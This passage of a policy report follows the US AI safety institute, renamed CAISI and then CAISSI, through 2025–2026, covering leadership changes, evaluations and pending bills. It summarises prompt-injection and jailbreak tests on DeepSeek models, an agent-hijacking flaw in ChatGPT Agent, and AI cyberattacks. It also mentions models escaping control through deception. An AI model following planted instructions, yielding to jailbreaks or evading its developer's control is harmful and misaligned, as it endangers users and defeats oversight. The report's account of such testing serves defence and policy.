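The last possibility was a stopgap spending bill in mid-December. Axios' *Tech measures are not in the new CR* (2024) reported that negotiators dropped several technology measures from the first version when they replaced it with one endorsed by Trump. The change did not affect AISI, because even the first version had left out the AI bills.

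On December 18, the day Congress passed the defense bill, Cantwell formally reported the Senate bill to the full chamber. LegiList shows that it was placed on the Senate calendar that day, with no action afterward. The House bill had not advanced since its committee vote on September 11, according to AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act*. Neither bill received a floor vote, and both expired when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

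## What happened to the institute, and the new bills of 2026

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted that repeal would mean dismantling AISI, but the office stayed open because it operated under NIST's general authority. Its purpose was less secure, because on January 23 Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to change or cancel whatever conflicted with his own AI policy. Elizabeth Kelly left as director in February. Soon afterward NIST dismissed dozens of probationary employees, most of them recent hires, which was a worrying sign for an office barely a year old.

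### A new name and a new mission

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's announcement, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", though AISI never had regulatory power.

Lutnick kept most of the institute's practical work. CAISI would still sign voluntary agreements with developers, test their models for dangerous abilities and help NIST write voluntary standards. But he told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and his examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He did not mention models that escape human control through deception, which had also been on Biden's list of dangers. By the autumn of 2026, this was one of the dangers that worried Congress most.

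He also gave the center new tasks, mostly related to foreign competition. It was to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors and foreign influence in foreign models, and represent the United States abroad in opposing what he considered unnecessary regulation of American companies. The coalition had wanted AISI to defend American influence over technical standards, so this part of the mission was close to what many of the companies had asked for.

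### What CAISI tested

CAISI released its best-known evaluation on September 30, 2025. Its staff downloaded three models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, ran them on CAISI's servers, and compared them with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The American models generally did better, especially at software engineering and cybersecurity tasks.

The security tests showed larger differences. In one, testers planted malicious instructions in material that an AI agent had to read while working for a user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as those built on American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

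These numbers are useful to anyone choosing a model, but they are weak evidence of whether the coalition got what it wanted. The coalition had asked for testing before release, which depends on developers' cooperation. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models after their release, and it needed no agreement with the company because DeepSeek publishes its models.

CAISI's work with OpenAI was closer to that. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. An intruder who combined them with a hijacking attack could have taken control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The voluntary arrangement worked well in this case, but OpenAI had a strong incentive to fix flaws that endangered its own customers. It would be harder for such an arrangement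 to work if a finding meant delaying a profitable model.

### Directors, money and the White House in 2026

The center then lost two directors in four months. The administration hired the first in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

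The center also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center from the Associated Press for a November story.

According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million in funding for fiscal 2026. That was the same ceiling as in 2024 and about an eighth of what Britain's institute has.

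Meanwhile, at the start of June 2026, Trump gave pre-deployment testing a larger role in federal policy by signing an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. The center has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). So the president adopted the coalition's main request, in some form, without waiting for Congress.

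How substantial the reviews are is hard to judge because the White House kept the terms private. In August it outlined the framework to a handful of technology companies. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that in September more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for the framework's release, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework under freedom-of-information law.

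By mid-October the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Information, a news website, reported on October 12 that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center, according to Reuters' summary of the report. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made AI decisions.

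Two former officials gave a similar account in November, though they described the new reporting line as informal. The Associated Press reported that some critics worried the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, but because the center no longer publishes, outsiders would have little chance of noticing if someone changed its conclusions.

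None of these changes needed a vote in Congress, and the 2024 bills would have prevented only some of them. The Senate bill would have written AISI's name into law and required the institute to assess AI systems, but neither bill would have stopped an administration from dismissing a director.

### The second attempt at a law

Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell were the first to try again. On February 26, 2026, they introduced S. 3952, the U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), with Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper. Its title is the same as that of their 2024 bill except for the year. The bill would write the center into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). It went to the Senate Commerce Committee, now chaired by Ted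 Cruz, the main opponent of the 2024 bill.

The House moved faster. Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), on June 18. His cosponsors included Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, and Brian Babin, the Republican chair of the House Science Committee. The committee approved the bill unanimously a week later.

Members again argued about money. In 2024 the committee's Republican chair had said $10 million was more than enough. The new bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, and Babin wanted to raise the figure. Obernolte called his own bill's amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million a year. He withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew how much the center needed and that members would have a better idea when the bill was ready for the floor. Roll Call reported that he also withdrew an amendment to lift the limit on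 technical experts.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version prepared for the vote, has much in common with Obernolte's 2024 bill. Testing would be voluntary for developers, and the center would have no power to regulate them. The amendment also keeps the 2024 bill's limit of 15 specially hired experts and its ban on any federal, state, local or tribal government using information from a company to regulate the activity it concerns. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had called that ban "highly risky".

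The secrecy rule resembles the one in the 2024 Senate bill but is looser. The center could not publish what a company supplied without the company's consent, and nobody could get it through a freedom-of-information request. But the rule would not stop the center from passing the information to other agencies. If testers found that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, they could tell the Department of Homeland Security which model it was, something the 2024 Senate bill might not have allowed.

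Several provisions are new:

- The center would have to evaluate AI systems, including those from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In the 2024 House bill, evaluation was optional.
- It would have to set up a process for voluntary testing agreements, covering classified as well as unclassified work.
- Its director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send advice straight to the National Security Council.
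- The Commerce Secretary could study moving the center out of NIST to another part of the department.

The director's discretion weakens the duty to evaluate. NIST, acting through the center's director, would have 180 days to define which systems the duty covers, and an unsympathetic director could define them narrowly. The bill also does not require testing before release. The director would decide whether to publish, so the center could publish as little as it did in 2026. Its publications would go through NIST's usual internal review, but only as far as the director thought practicable.

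The bill would also rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The word "safety" does not appear in the text, which refers to national security, economic security and reliability. The table of contents still uses the center's old name. The bill also authorizes funding beyond the end of the program, which would expire five years after enactment. If Congress passed the bill in 2026, the center would lose its legal basis before most or all of fiscal 2032.

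### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

Two weeks before introducing H.R. 9363, Obernolte released a much larger proposal with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would authorize the center as part of a national law on AI.

| | H.R. 9363 | Obernolte-Trahan draft |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Center for AI Security and Innovation | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
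| Authorized money | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027–2029, plus fees |
| Special hiring of technical experts | Up to 15 people | No limit |
| Duties on developers | None | Published risk plans, incident reports, outside audits |
| Regulatory use of information from companies | Banned | Banned |
| State AI laws | No change | Three-year block on laws about developing models |
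| Center's authorization expires | After five years | After three years |

The draft revives several ideas from the 2024 Senate bill, including testbeds, alliances on international standards, and checks on temporary staff from outside government. But it would make the center part of a system of enforceable rules, which neither 2024 bill would have done.

Those rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the general threshold in Biden's order. Developers that train such models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model causes death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of several ways, such as by helping to develop a biological weapon or evading its developer's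 control. Developers would generally have 15 days to report a serious safety incident. Violations could cost them up to $1 million a day.

The center would license private organizations to audit the developers. It would review the audits and refer possible violations to the Attorney General. It could charge fees to auditors and large developers and spend them without a further appropriation. An office that had operated on $10 million a year would then depend much less on Congress's annual budget, but it would depend partly on money from companies it oversaw. It could not charge more than its costs.

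The draft has the same ban as H.R. 9363 on using a company's information to regulate it, but the center is also expected to send audit findings to the Attorney General for enforcement. These provisions may conflict, because a developer could argue that the ban covers information it gave for an audit. The section on the center does not resolve the question.

The biggest dispute was over state law. For three years, the draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the block would cover a California law that makes developers summarize their training data. Federal rules would also replace laws on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois, though state attorneys general could enforce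 the federal rules.

Brad Carson, whose group had helped lead the 2024 coalition, called preemption a "generational mistake". He said it would turn the minimum set by current state laws into a federal maximum and keep states from dealing with new harms. His group had already started an advertising campaign in Massachusetts to press Trahan to oppose preemption. The proposal Carson was fighting would also have authorized AISI with ten times its current funding. In 2024 he had called authorizing AISI the most important AI policy Congress could pass that year.

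His position was consistent with the October 2024 letter, which had not asked for any limit on state laws. But TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association had signed the same letter, and they wanted a federal institute partly because it would help them argue for such limits. The coalition could avoid this disagreement while it asked only for a voluntary testing office. Once authorization was part of a general AI law, the coalition's members had to decide what they would accept in exchange for it.

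### The signers and the Senate talks

The 2024 signers have kept campaigning, but mostly not as a group. Americans for Responsible Innovation led the April 2026 request for more money and the September letter about the White House framework. OpenAI separately urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

OpenAI had also moved beyond the 2024 request. On September 9, 2026, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. The same day, according to LaCasse, it contacted congressional offices to ask members to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation". Cyberattacks by AI systems had changed the debate over the summer. One such attack, on the AI company Hugging Face in July, grew out of an OpenAI test, and Senator Josh Hawley planned to investigate.

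In 2024 Cruz had dismissed the most extreme dangers of AI as "all theoretical", but by September 2026 he was negotiating a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. People familiar with the talks told Semafor that the main prompt was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who had warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. They said the senators might introduce the bill within a week. On October 7 Roll Call described Thune as still working on a bill, without Cantwell. Cruz said he wanted "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety and a federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws.

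Cantwell released her own outline that day. Under it, NIST would set standards for frontier models, and the government and outside groups would test those models continuously. Independent auditors would check that developers met the standards, and developers would have to report safety incidents. A committee aide said senators still had to negotiate the penalties, which could be civil or criminal. The outline went far beyond the voluntary standards in S. 3952, which Cantwell had cosponsored in February.

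### The position in December 2026

The White House preferred agreements with companies. On September 29, Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Four of the firms (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had signed the 2024 letter. At the event, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

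On December 3 the White House said the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The center's role in this is unclear. As of early November, the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies kept their promises, according to ABC News.

As of early December, Congress had still not authorized the center. Any bill that has not passed both chambers will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. To meet that deadline, supporters would probably need to attach authorization to a larger bill, which they failed to do in 2024.

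Democrats won both houses in November, which puts Cantwell in line to chair the Commerce Committee again. She would find it easier to get a bill through committee than in 2024, but a new law would ordinarily still need Trump's signature, and the testing she now proposes is compulsory.
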